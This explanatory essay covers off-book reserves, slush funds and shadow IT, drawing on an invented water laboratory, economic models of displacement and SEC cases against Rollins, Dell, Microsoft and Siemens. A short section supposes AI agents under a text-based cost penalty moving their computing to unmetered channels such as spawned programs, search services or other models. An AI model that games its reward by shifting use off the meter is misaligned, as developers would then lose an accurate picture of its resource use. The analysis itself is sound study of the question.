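# Off-book reserves, slush funds and shadow IT in organizations, and what they suggest about AI agents

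## What it means for a resource to be off the books

Off-book resources are money, equipment or computing that part of an organization can use but that its official accounts leave out or describe wrongly. The practice is old and has several names. Accountants write about cookie-jar reserves, prosecutors about slush funds, public auditors about unreported surpluses and security staff about shadow IT. The subject has recently grown to include AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps and use computing as they go, because the companies that run them have to decide which part of that use to measure.

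An invented example is the testing laboratory of a city-owned water company, which needs instruments to test samples, computing to analyse the results, and money for staff and chemicals. The finance office keeps the ledger and reports to the city council, which sets the laboratory's budget. A stores manager keeps the equipment register, and the IT department keeps an inventory of computers, software and online services. According to these records, the laboratory has a budget of 5 million, eleven instruments, thirty laptops and access to the company's computing cluster, which the laboratory pays for by the hour out of its budget.

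The staff can draw on more than this. The laboratory guarantees its commercial tests, and its manager has recorded a liability of 700,000 for repeating faulty ones, although her own figures support only 400,000. A bank fund holds 600,000 in fees from private customers, but the budget report to the council gives the balance as 200,000. A chemical supplier is holding 50,000 that the laboratory paid on an invoice for reagents it never received. A twelfth instrument, donated by a laboratory that closed, is in a back room. One analyst runs her larger models on a free cloud account that she opened with a private email address.

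An *official account* is a record of money or other resources that the organization's controllers see and rely on, such as the ledger, the equipment register or the IT inventory. An *off-book resource* is anything of value that a unit can use and that the official accounts omit or misdescribe. Neither definition implies theft, and nobody in the example has taken anything for personal use. Whether a resource is off the books also depends on the controller. The council can see a third of the 600,000 in fee money, although the company's banker can see all of it.

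The first pair of terms described holdings, and a second pair describes use. A *charged channel* is a route to a resource, such as the computing cluster, where someone measures the use and counts it against the user through a price, a budget or a penalty. An *uncharged channel* is a route to the same resource, or to a substitute for it, where nobody measures the use or nobody counts it against the user. The analyst's cloud account is uncharged as far as the laboratory's budget is concerned. The two distinctions often coincide, but not always. The company's meeting rooms are on every register and the laboratory pays nothing to use them, so they are on the books and uncharged.

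### Where the record fails

These practices differ in where the official account goes wrong, which largely determines what a controller must do to find them.

| Practice | In the laboratory | Where the record fails | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie-jar reserve | Guarantee liability of 700,000 | The entry exists but its value is wrong | Redoing the estimate from the evidence of the time |
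| Hidden surplus | Fee balance of 600,000, reported as 200,000 | One ledger has the money, another leaves it out | Comparing the two ledgers |
| Slush fund | 50,000 held by the supplier | An outside body holds the money, or a false description covers it | Checking deliveries and the supplier's own books |
| Shadow IT | The analyst's cloud account | Nobody ever made an entry | Scanning the network, or asking staff |

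A *cookie-jar reserve* is a liability that managers deliberately set too high in good periods so that they can release it to raise profit in bad ones. Recording a liability lowers this year's profit by the same amount, and reversing part of it in a later year raises that year's profit. The laboratory's manager has therefore moved 300,000 of profit out of a good year and can bring it back when she needs it. The reserve contains no cash, but it lets her report a better result later, which is valuable to anyone whose superiors judge by reported results. Levitt (1998), in *The "Numbers Game"*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described companies doing this with their estimates for returned goods, loan losses and warranty costs.

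The entry can remain visible in the accounts the whole time. In *Cookie Jar Reserves*, a speech by the chief accountant of the SEC's enforcement division, Schuetze (1999) complained that outside auditors had only management's assertion to check reorganization reserves against. He had seen managers raise the amounts arbitrarily and then add the excess to later income without disclosing it, in portions small enough to escape attention.

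A *hidden surplus* is money that a public body lawfully received and still holds but does not report to those who set its budget, as happened in California's parks department until 2012. Because a correct figure exists somewhere in the organization, the natural remedy is *reconciliation*, which means comparing two independently kept records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Reconciliation does little against a cookie-jar reserve, since every ledger may show the same inflated number.

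A *slush fund* is money that its holders keep outside the official accounts for spending they do not want anyone to examine. The private-sector article of the United Nations Convention against Corruption lists most of the methods. It requires states to prohibit off-the-books accounts, inadequately identified transactions, records of expenditure that never took place, liabilities entered with a false purpose, false documents, and the early destruction of bookkeeping records. The last two damage the evidence that a reconciliation would need. The prohibition covers these acts only where someone commits them in order to carry out one of the Convention's offences, such as bribery. It is therefore much narrower than the idea of an off-book resource, and would not cover most of what the laboratory has been doing.

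*Shadow IT* consists of software, devices or online services that people use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval. In its guidance *Shadow IT*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) refers to "unknown assets" that asset management does not account for, with examples ranging from wifi access points to company files in an employee's personal cloud storage. According to the NCSC, people usually use shadow IT because the approved tools lack storage or a function they need, or because the process for requesting something better is slow. In *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) use the term only for covert systems, and they call technology that a business unit runs openly and in agreement with the IT department *business-managed IT*. *Shadow AI* is shadow IT that consists of AI tools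 or AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* also uses the term this way.

The laboratory's twelfth instrument is not IT, but it is missing from the records just as the cloud account is. There is no wrong figure to correct and no second ledger to compare, so a controller has to go and look to find either one.

### Padding a budget is something else

Suppose the laboratory needs 4.6 million for the year, asks for 5 million and gets it. The extra 400,000 gives the manager room to manoeuvre, much as the hidden fee money does, but it is on the books. The council approved the full 5 million, the ledger accurately shows all of it, and an auditor could trace every payment. However, the council doesn't know how much the laboratory needs.

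The cookie-jar reserve most closely resembles an inflated budget request, since in both a manager overstates a future cost. But a budget request is a bid that the council can refuse or cut, whereas a liability in the accounts is a statement of what the organization already owes, and readers rely on it without having had a say.

Padding can turn into an off-book resource. If the laboratory still has 400,000 to spend in December, the manager may pay a friendly supplier for goods she does not want yet, against an invoice that falsely records them as delivered. The money is then in a slush fund. There is a good deal of evidence that managers pad their requests. It bears on one source of off-book money and the motive for it, but does not establish that anyone has moved money off the books.

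### Two hard cases

The definition of a cookie-jar reserve contains the word "deliberately", and a prudent reserve that proves too large shows how much depends on it. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules companies in many countries follow, works through a warranty example in the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. A company expects 75% of its goods to have no defects, 20% to have minor ones and 5% to have major ones. Minor defects in every item would cost 1 million to repair, and major defects in every item would cost 4 million. The company weights each cost by its probability:

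(0.75 × 0) + (0.20 × 1,000,000) + (0.05 × 4,000,000) = 400,000

Now suppose repairs come to only 150,000 for the year. The company will release the extra 250,000 in its reserve, which will raise profit. To an outsider, this looks the same as drawing on a cookie-jar reserve.

The IASB asks companies for their best estimate of a provision at the time, requires them to review it at the end of every reporting period, and tells them to reverse it once a payment is no longer probable. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, a change of estimate that follows from new information is not the correction of an error, and the company discloses the nature and amount of the change. A company that does correct an error can't use hindsight, so if it corrects an old figure for sick leave, it must ignore a severe influenza season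 that came afterwards.

The prudent reserve was therefore never off the books. It would have been if the managers had held evidence for 400,000 and recorded 700,000, because uncertainty does not justify deliberate overstatement, and intentionally misstating a figure to achieve a particular presentation breaks the rules even when the sum is immaterial. In a less clear case, managers set a reserve honestly, learn a year later that it is too big, and leave it alone because it might be useful. The reserve becomes a cookie jar when they sign accounts they know to be wrong, even though no figure has changed. An innocent reserve differs from a cookie jar in what the managers knew and when, which the accounts do not show.

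The definition of shadow IT can cover very small cases, such as an employee using her own phone once to return a client's call. If her employer has a working policy on personal devices, the NCSC does not count it as shadow IT, because the organization keeps some control over its data on the phone. Without such a policy, the phone technically meets the definition for the length of the call, because it is being used for work without the IT department's knowledge.

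It would be pedantic to count a single work call on an employee's own phone as an off-book resource. The department has gained nothing that it can draw on again, and the company has no data on the phone to lose. That changes if she starts to keep client files on it, or if her colleagues come to depend on it when the office system is down. A sensible reading therefore requires repeated use or stored data. Some questionnaires don't draw this line. If a questionnaire includes anyone who has *ever* used an unapproved device for work, it will count the caller alongside an analyst with an unapproved cloud account, and the resulting figure will be very high.

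### AI agents and what their developers meter

An *AI agent* is an AI model that acts in a loop through tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs. The model chooses a step, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Developers train many such models by *reinforcement learning*: the model attempts a task, a grading procedure turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and the training adjusts the model so that behaviour which earned high rewards becomes more likely. A developer who wants the agent to be economical can add a *cost penalty*, an amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of a measured resource:

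reward = task score − (penalty per unit × measured units)

The formula includes only what the developer measures. If the developer counts only the text that the model generates, each extra page of reasoning lowers the reward, but starting a program on the same machine, calling a search service or using a second model does not. These last three are uncharged channels. They exist because of what the developer chose to measure, whether or not the agent conceals anything.

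This differs from the laboratory, whose manager knew that her liability was too high. Whether an agent breaks a rule by handing its work to an unmetered service depends on what its instructions allow. Shadow AI is a separate matter, in which an employee goes around the IT department to use an AI tool. The agent and the laboratory share the possibility of *displacement*, in which a practice moves from a watched or charged channel to another one after someone introduces a control. A penalty on generated text might reduce an agent's consumption or move it somewhere the developer is not counting, and the measured figure would fall either way.

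### Counting what people hide

Known cases of off-book resources are mostly the ones that somebody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, put the difficulty in one line of probability. If F stands for a firm's committing fraud, then

Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given F)

The share of firms that commit fraud can be estimated by dividing the share caught by the chance that a fraud comes to light. Case files show how many firms were caught, but not how likely detection was. To estimate that chance, Dyck and his co-authors used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001, which exposed its former clients to unusually close scrutiny. They compared the frauds that surfaced among those clients with those that surfaced elsewhere, and estimated that about one fraud in three comes to light, with a 95% confidence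 interval from 0.24 to 0.45. If the authorities catch 3 firms in 100, then about 9 in 100 have committed fraud, and the interval allows anything from about 7 to more than 12.

The estimate that one in three cases is detected is, if anything, too high, because even the close scrutiny of Andersen's clients may not have found everything. The securities cases behind it are also allegations that ended in settlements, so no court ruled on intent, which is what distinguishes a cookie jar reserve from a bad guess. The estimate covers large American listed companies, and nothing justifies applying it to city laboratories or cloud accounts.

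The cases that are caught are also unrepresentative of the rest. Dyck and colleagues note that the SEC issued an average of 54 accounting enforcement releases a year between 2001 and 2014, compared with 220 securities class actions, and that it lacks the budget to pursue every fraud. Its files show in detail how a scheme worked and who signed what, but they can't be used to estimate how common fraud is, and they probably include few schemes that were small or competently run.

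Surveys can reach people nobody has caught, but they reveal only what respondents know about and will admit. Klotz and colleagues report that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT in their own companies, so the results depend heavily on who is asked. The NCSC warns that when an organization blames staff for shadow IT, their colleagues stop mentioning their own. A crackdown can therefore reduce the number of known cases even if no cloud accounts are closed.

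Before-and-after studies have a related weakness. They can show that a recorded balance fell after a rule changed, but not whether the money went back to the treasury or to a friendly supplier. Randomised audits are better at isolating the effect of a control, because the control is assigned at random, but they measure that effect only on what auditors can check. We can use theory to predict which way use should move when a channel acquires a price, but not to estimate how much use there is to move.

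## Theory: why charging for one channel moves use to another

The water company's laboratory pays for the computing cluster by the hour, and its analyst also has a cloud account that the finance office does not know about. A small model with invented numbers is enough to work out what happens when the company raises the hourly price.

Let x be the units of computing that the laboratory uses on the metered cluster, y the units it uses on unmetered accounts, and T = x + y its true total. The staff run their most useful jobs first, so each further unit is worth a little less than the last:

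marginal value = 20 − 0.1T

A metered unit costs the laboratory 10 + t, where t is a charge that the company sets. An unmetered unit costs it 12 + 0.2y, where y is the amount of unmetered use. The 12 covers the trouble of opening accounts, moving data and doing without support. The cost rises with y because more unmetered use is harder to hide.

The manager adds units until the next one is worth no more than it costs, and takes each from whichever channel is cheaper at that point. When she uses both channels, the marginal value and both marginal costs must be equal:

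20 − 0.1T = 10 + t, so T = 100 − 10t

12 + 0.2y = 10 + t, so y = 5t − 10

x = T − y = 110 − 15t

These formulas hold for charges between 2 and about 7.3. Below 2, even the first hidden unit costs more than a metered one, so y is zero and the meter is accurate. Above 7.3, the laboratory stops using the cluster, and y solves 20 − 0.1y = 12 + 0.2y.

| Charge t | Expected penalty per hidden unit | Metered use x | Hidden use y | True use T |
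|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

At a charge of 4, metered use falls by 50 units but true use falls by only 40, so a fifth of the apparent saving is use that has moved off the meter. At a charge of 8, the meter reads zero while the laboratory still uses about 27 units, and raising the charge to 80 would change nothing.

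As long as the laboratory still uses the cluster, hiding does not increase its total use. At a charge of 4, it would use 60 units with or without a hidden channel, because the last unit costs 14 either way. Hiding does change the record, and it raises the cost: the ten hidden units cost the laboratory 130, although the cluster could have supplied them for 100. The manager hides them anyway, because the company would have billed her 140. The hidden channel raises total use only when metered use falls to zero. At a charge of 8, the laboratory uses 26.7 units with the hidden channel and 20 without it.

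Now suppose the company starts inspecting, so that each hidden unit carries an expected penalty of 2. At a charge of 4, the first hidden unit costs 14, the same as a metered one, and each further hidden unit costs more. Hidden use returns to zero and metered use rises from 50 to 60. The laboratory's true use has not changed, but a controller who watched only the meter would conclude that inspections had made it more wasteful. The penalty has to be at least t − 2 to stop all hiding. At a charge of 8, a penalty of 2 would leave the laboratory using 20 units, all of them hidden.

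The model shows the direction of displacement, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how large displacement usually is. Researchers have measured displacement among companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American accounting rules, and among officials facing audits and inspections.

### What a penalty has to achieve

A company can produce an expected penalty of 2 with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, or a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 200. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, worked out when such combinations are equivalent. He assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. The expected utility of an offence is

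p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, Y the income from the offence and U the value the person puts on income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive to anyone who prefers more income to less. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product p × f matters. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to a proportional rise in the punishment, and someone who likes risk responds more to the same rise in the probability.

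Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least by making detection very rare and punishment very severe, because catching people costs money and the same product of probability and severity deters the same number of offences. He also noted that juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe. This problem is probably larger inside a company, where few finance directors would dismiss a good analyst over a cloud account. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which offenders usually responded more to the probability of punishment than to its severity, but this finding may not apply to laboratory managers, whose attitude to risk may differ.

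Becker's essay discusses displacement briefly in a footnote. He says that a person's offences also depend on the probabilities and punishments for competing offences, and he cites evidence that offenders substitute one offence for another. The two-channel model applies the same idea to a choice in which one option is legal and has a price.

### Charging less when the other channel has no meter

Sometimes nobody can inspect the second channel. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the equivalent problem in pay: an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects curiosity and creative thinking. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, the best reward per measured unit is

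α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measurement is σ². If the tasks compete for the same effort, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be lower. The best reward can even be zero for a useful task that the employer measures perfectly.

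The formula assumes that pay is a straight-line function of the measurement, that errors are normally distributed, and that the worker does some of the unmeasured task without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a stronger result for a case where an owner can measure a home builder's punctuality but not his care and courtesy. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder minds only his total effort, not how he divides it, the best straight-line contract is a fixed fee.

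A charge on the cluster likewise rewards restraint in only one channel. Suppose every unit of computing, metered or hidden, costs the rest of the company 4 in ways the laboratory ignores. If the cluster were the only channel, the right charge would be 4. When hidden computing is also available, the net benefit is the value of the laboratory's work minus the costs of computing, hiding and harm to others. It is 150 at a charge of 4 and 160 at a charge of 2, and it peaks at about 163 at a charge of 2.67. Adding the expected penalty of 2 to a charge of 4 raises the net benefit to 180, if inspection costs nothing. This is about 17 more than the best charge achieves alone, so the company should pay up to that amount for inspections and otherwise lower the charge.

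An employer can also close the second channel. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that banning an activity, such as personal telephone calls at work, is easier than limiting it. They prove that the employer should ban more activities when poor measurement keeps rewards weak. They also assume that the ban works, which is doubtful for an account the employer doesn't know about.

### Motives that a price leaves out

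The laboratory in the model hides its computing only to avoid a charge. The manager reported only 200,000 of the 600,000 in fee money, even though nobody was charging her for it.

She may fear that the council will cut her budget if it sees the rest. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed a similar fear among managers whose planners use this year's performance to set next year's target. A good result brings a reward now but a harder target later, a problem that was prominent in discussions of Soviet factories (Bhaskar, 2014). However, the practice does not necessarily produce the fear. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that companies raise targets after good performance but rejected the hypothesis that this weakens senior managers' incentives. For public agencies, the Mercatus Center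 notes that stories of officials spending leftovers to avoid cuts are far more common than evidence of why they do it.

The manager may also want to even out good and bad years. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, argue that an organization facing uncertain demand has reason to build up a rainy-day fund early in the year, and must rush to spend it if the budget expires. As Chicago Booth describes their remedy, agencies should be free to carry unused money into the next year, which meets the need for a reserve, and Congress should not use the leftovers as a guide to cutting budgets, which addresses the fear of cuts. The US Justice Department has been allowed to carry over some of its IT money since 1992, and Liebman and Mahoney found no year-end surge in its IT spending and no drop in quality. Because this evidence concerns wasteful spending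 in one department, it makes it only plausible that an open reserve would also reduce hidden ones. A manager who smooths reported profit with a cookie-jar reserve has a different need, and might respond to superiors who judged her on several years together.

Speed fits into the model more easily, since Becker treats time spent in a queue as a price. If delays in getting cluster time cost the laboratory the equivalent of 4 per unit, then even with no charge it will use 50 units on the cluster and hide 10. An expected penalty of 2 would stop the hiding, but the staff would still wait. Halving the delay would also stop it, and metered use would rise to 80. A faster approval process, or an approved service as convenient as the private one, is therefore the natural control when the motive is speed.

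None of these concessions would influence someone concealing a bribe. He wants to avoid the record itself, so he would want unrecorded money even if official money were free to use. Becker makes this point about cash, which has an advantage over cheques in illegal deals because it leaves no record. The controls that can work here are detection and punishment, helped by records that outsiders keep and the payer cannot alter.

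### People who would not hide anyway

The main objection to this theory is that many people follow norms even when cheating pays. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants privately observed a random result, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. Nobody could catch an individual lying, so people who cared only about money would all have reported the highest-paying result. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this share changed little when the stakes were raised 500-fold.

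These participants had to tell a plain lie for their own benefit. The analyst with the cloud account may never have told such a lie, and probably thinks she is helping the company. Experiments on budget requests are closer to her manager's position, but their results conflict. According to *The robustness of honesty effects on budget proposals*, an earlier experiment found that requiring a factual statement in the request did not reduce padding when a superior could reject the budget, but the new experiments found a strong effect of honesty under some conditions.

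Taxes provide a test outside the laboratory. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) studied a compulsory local church tax in Bavaria. The church could check payments but never had. About 80% of members paid less than they owed. Later figures from J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* show that 92% of those who underpaid gave nothing. The researchers then sent randomly chosen members letters announcing a chance of an audit. People who had been underpaying paid more, while those who had already paid in full hardly reacted. Each account therefore fits some of the members, but the price account fits most.

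People may also cheat little because they have few opportunities. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) analysed randomised audits of Danish taxpayers and found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that employers, banks or other third parties reported to the authorities, and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. An organization that meters nearly everything may find little hidden use for the same reason, so finding little does not prove that its staff are honest.

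A controller who wants to separate the two accounts needs a measure of true use that does not come from the meter, and must change one thing at a time. If price alone matters, every department should start hiding use once the charge passes that department's threshold, whereas a department that follows a norm will hide nothing whatever the charge. Announcing inspections should reduce hiding only among departments that respond to price. The reduction should be larger when inspection is more likely, as Kleven and colleagues found with letters threatening audits.

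Making use visible without attaching any penalty is a sharper test, because it should not affect people who care only about money. Abeler and colleagues found significantly less over-reporting when the experimenters could see the true result, even though lying had no material consequences in the experiment. Letters that appeal only to conscience should also work only through norms, but Dwenger and colleagues found that such letters generally had little effect in Bavaria.

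Suppose the model includes both types of department, and a fifth never hide anything, a share borrowed from the church tax. At a charge of 4, the average department would use 52 metered units and 8 hidden ones, still 60 in total. At a charge of 8, the meter would show an average of 4 units, while true use would be about 25. The honest fifth would make the official account somewhat more accurate, but at the higher charge most of the computing would still be missing from it.

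## Enforcement files: cookie-jar reserves and slush funds in companies

Regulators and prosecutors have produced the most detailed accounts of how managers keep profit or money off the books, because they can demand emails, ledgers and bank statements and question the people who made the entries. Some of their files are more reliable than others. A complaint contains allegations that the SEC would have to prove at trial. Companies often settle before trial without admitting or denying anything, as Rollins, Dell and Microsoft did in the cases below. Siemens settled with the SEC on the same terms, but it also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and agreed that a long statement of facts was true.

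### A reserve, entry by entry

Suppose the firm that makes the water company's pumps has 50 million publicly traded shares. In a very good quarter, its profit before warranty costs is $36 million. Its engineers' figures support a warranty cost of $4 million for the pumps it has just sold, but the finance director records $7 million.

Accountants enter every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Debiting an expense lowers profit, and crediting a liability raises the amount that the company says it owes. The reserve needs three kinds of entry (in millions of dollars):

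| When | Debit | Credit | Effect on that quarter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong quarter: record the estimate | Warranty expense 7 | Warranty liability 7 | −7 |
| Following months: pay for repairs | Warranty liability 4 | Cash 4 | None |
| Weak quarter: release part of the excess | Warranty liability 1 | Warranty expense 1 | +1 |

Cash moves only when the company pays for repairs. Once it has paid for them all, $3 million of the liability is left with no repairs to cover. In the weak quarter, the finance director turns $1 million of it back into profit and keeps $2 million for later.

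Earnings per share are profit divided by the number of shares. If the company's honest profit in the weak quarter is $26 million, and there is no tax, the results are as follows:

| Earnings per share | Strong quarter | Weak quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' forecast | 57 cents | 54 cents |
| On honest figures | 64 cents | 52 cents |
| As reported | 58 cents | 54 cents |

Investors see earnings fall by 4 cents when they really fell by 12, and they never learn that the company missed a forecast. The reserve has not created any profit. Reported profit for the two quarters is $2 million lower than actual profit because that amount is still recorded as a liability.

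In his 1998 speech, Levitt said companies used such accounting because of how the stock market reacts to small misses. He cited a large company that fell short of its forecast by a penny a share and lost more than 6% of its value in a day. If investors valued the pump maker at $2 billion, a 6% fall would cost its shareholders $120 million, although a penny a share is only $500,000 of profit.

Rounding can make the necessary release even smaller. With an honest profit of $26.7 million, the pump maker would earn 53.4 cents a share and report 53. Releasing another $50,000 would bring earnings to 53.5 cents a share, which rounds up to 54. The $50,000 is less than 0.2% of the quarter's profit, and an auditor looking for large errors might well let it pass. Levitt rejected the defence that such amounts are immaterial, and asked why companies worked so hard to create errors that didn't matter. He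 knew of one Fortune 500 company whose auditors had pointed out a significant error, which the company excused by applying a ceiling of 6% of earnings.

One of his remedies was a published table of each such liability, with the opening balance, the closing balance and every movement in between. The pump maker's table would show 7 added, 4 spent and 1 released. An analyst could work out from it that the release had supplied the missing two cents, but not whether the original 7 had been an honest estimate.

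### Rollins, Dell and Microsoft

According to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022), the pest control company Rollins reduced its reserves in the first quarter of 2016 and the second quarter of 2017 by enough to round its earnings per share up to the next penny, which let it meet analysts' forecasts. The chief financial officer, Paul Northen, directed these adjustments without analysing whether the accounting rules allowed them, and didn't adequately record his reasons. The SEC also found poorly documented entries in several other quarters between 2016 and 2018. Rollins paid $8 million and Northen paid $100,000, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

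The case is a clear example of a company releasing reserves to hit a number. It is weaker evidence of a cookie jar, because the SEC found that Rollins had no support for reducing the reserves and did not have to show that anyone had inflated them earlier. If the reserves were about right before the reductions, they were too small afterward, which is the opposite of the overstatement that creates a cookie jar.

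The emails and schedules in the SEC's *Complaint* (2010) against the computer maker Dell are much better evidence of intent. The SEC alleged that in fiscal years 2002 to 2005 Dell kept a general reserve called the "Strat Fund" in a miscellaneous liabilities account that executives knew by its number, 24990. The chief accounting officer told his subordinates to move any money no longer needed for real liabilities into the company's central reserves, and he asked for a schedule of the balances at least once a quarter. Over 14 quarters, Dell made at least 23 releases from these reserves. It recorded 16 of them after the quarter had ended, while staff were closing the books and could see what the results would be without the releases.

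American accounting rules prohibited all of this. According to the SEC's summary, a company may not hold a reserve for general business risks, and it must return any excess reserve to income as soon as it discovers the excess. Dell's staff were keeping a list of the excess reserves, so they already knew about them.

One reserve in Dell's division for Europe, the Middle East and Africa followed the same course as the pump maker's. In February 2004, the day before the division closed its books, Dell's chief financial officer asked a finance director whether the region had been "able to keep some cushion". The director replied that he had "put $16M away". In the next quarter, the region was struggling to reach operating income of $159 million. The chief financial officer said he needed $175 million and suggested that the director's successor find out what the director had "socked away". The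 successor released the $16 million.

Dell reported operating income of $192 million for the region in the first of these quarters. According to the SEC, reported income rose 3.1% in the next quarter, which implies about $198 million. With the $16 million counted in the earlier quarter, where it belonged, income fell 12.5%, from about $208 million to about $182 million. The release allowed Dell to show eight consecutive quarters of growth in the region.

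Dell paid $100 million to settle SEC fraud charges, and its founder, Michael Dell, paid $4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Dell agrees to pay $100 million to settle SEC fraud claims* (2010). Neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. These sums don't reliably show what a cookie-jar reserve costs a company, because they also settled a charge that Dell had concealed large payments from the chipmaker Intel. The SEC did not base its charges against Michael Dell on the reserves.

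Microsoft's reserves were larger, but the evidence of motive is thinner. The SEC's *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002) found that the company held between about $200 million and $900 million in unsupported reserves during its 1995 to 1998 fiscal years. Operating units had to calculate their reserves from formulas and documented analysis, and company policy required staff to reconcile every account with the general ledger at least quarterly. Senior finance staff added further reserves at headquarters on their own judgement, and Microsoft exempted these from the reconciliation.

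One of the exempted reserves was for obsolete inventory. By June 1997, this reserve and the operating units' own reserves had together reduced the recorded value of Microsoft's inventory to below zero. Anyone who compared the reserve with the inventory it was supposed to cover would have noticed, and a reconciliation requires that kind of comparison.

The SEC found that Microsoft's filings had overstated income at some times and understated it at others, but it brought no fraud charge. Microsoft (2002) said that it would pay no penalty and restate no results. The order therefore shows that large reserves built up in the one place the company had exempted from its own control, but not that anyone put them there because of the exemption or used them to meet a forecast.

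### Getting money out of Siemens

A cookie-jar reserve contains no cash, but staff at Siemens, the German engineering group, used something similar to pay bribes. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Siemens accepted when it pleaded guilty, the medical division and several regional companies recorded a percentage of the price of certain projects as a liability. They later drew on these liabilities to pay supposed consultants, who passed money on as bribes. In the ledger, such a payment would look like Siemens settling a debt. Siemens paid out about $12.6 million this way after March 2001.

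The SEC's *Complaint* (2008) against Siemens covers the period from 12 March 2001, when the company listed its shares in New York, to 30 September 2007. The SEC counted at least 4,283 payments, totaling about $1.4 billion, to bribe government officials. It counted roughly 1,185 more, totaling about $391 million, that Siemens had not properly controlled and that were used at least in part for other illicit purposes, such as commercial bribery and embezzlement.

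The simplest method was to withdraw cash. Siemens had cash desks in its offices, and employees of the telecommunications division arrived with empty suitcases and left with up to a million euros at a time. The managers who requested the money could also authorise its collection. Employees carried it across borders and sometimes kept it in safes until they needed it.

Siemens' "four-eyes" principle required two managers to sign every important document, but managers often made exceptions when they needed money quickly. In other cases, the SEC alleged, they signed removable notes stuck to the withdrawal forms and later took the notes off, so the forms on file didn't show who had approved them. Some managers signed without checking anything. One official approved payments for the Russian subsidiary although he could not read the language of the supporting documents.

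Larger sums at Siemens went into bank accounts held by current and former employees or by shell companies. Two chief executives and two finance chiefs of the Venezuelan subsidiary controlled a numbered account in Panama. One of the finance chiefs estimated that he had paid out $5 million to $6 million a year from it, and he periodically destroyed the account statements.

Staff also misused the internal accounts that Siemens companies used to settle bills with one another. They kept some of these accounts in the names of unconsolidated entities (businesses whose figures the parent does not combine with its own) in countries including Ecuador and Nicaragua. They made many payments by hand because manual payments needed no supporting documents and bypassed the automated system. The SEC noted that Siemens had no central record of how many bank accounts people had opened on its behalf. Anyone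 trying to reconcile those accounts with the ledger would first have had to find out that they existed.

Most of the money reached officials through consultants. Siemens signed contracts for market research or technical help, received invoices, and paid them through its ordinary accounts, knowing that the consultants would do nothing except pass the money on. In Israel, about $20 million went through a consultant that was supposed to provide market intelligence on power stations but was really a clothing company in Hong Kong. Siemens also used payment intermediaries, which forwarded money to an account Siemens chose and kept a small fee.

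The SEC gives the following totals for each route, all of them minimum figures:

| Route | Total, $ million | When most payments had ended |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants and intermediaries | 982.7 | All but 27.5 before 15 November 2006 |
| Slush funds | 211 | All but 2.3 before 30 September 2004 |
| Cash and equivalents | 160.4 | All but 9.2 before 30 September 2004 |
| Internal accounts | 16.2 | About 99% before 30 September 2005 |
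| Sham supplier contracts, write-offs and others | 25.3 | No date |

About 70% of the money therefore passed through the official accounts under a false description. The books did not show the real purpose of these payments, so a controller who looked only for secret bank accounts would have missed most of the money.

### Whether closing one route opened another

The SEC divides the history of bribery at Siemens into three periods. Before 1999, German law did not prohibit bribing foreign officials, and the bribes were tax-deductible. Siemens' cost sheets listed payments to third parties, including bribes, as "useful expenditures". The company already had off-book accounts, partly because the countries where it was paying had their own laws against bribery.

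In the second period, from 1999 to 2003, Siemens mostly kept its old practices even though the law had changed. Germany outlawed foreign bribery in February 1999, and the New York listing brought the company under American rules two years later. In 2000 the general counsel proposed a company-wide list of consultants and a committee to review them, but the managing board rejected the proposal. The legal department also warned senior figures about particular off-book accounts, but the accounts stayed open. In the third period, from 2003 to 2006, board members missed or ignored clear signs of bribery in Nigeria and Italy, though the company finally imposed controls with some force.

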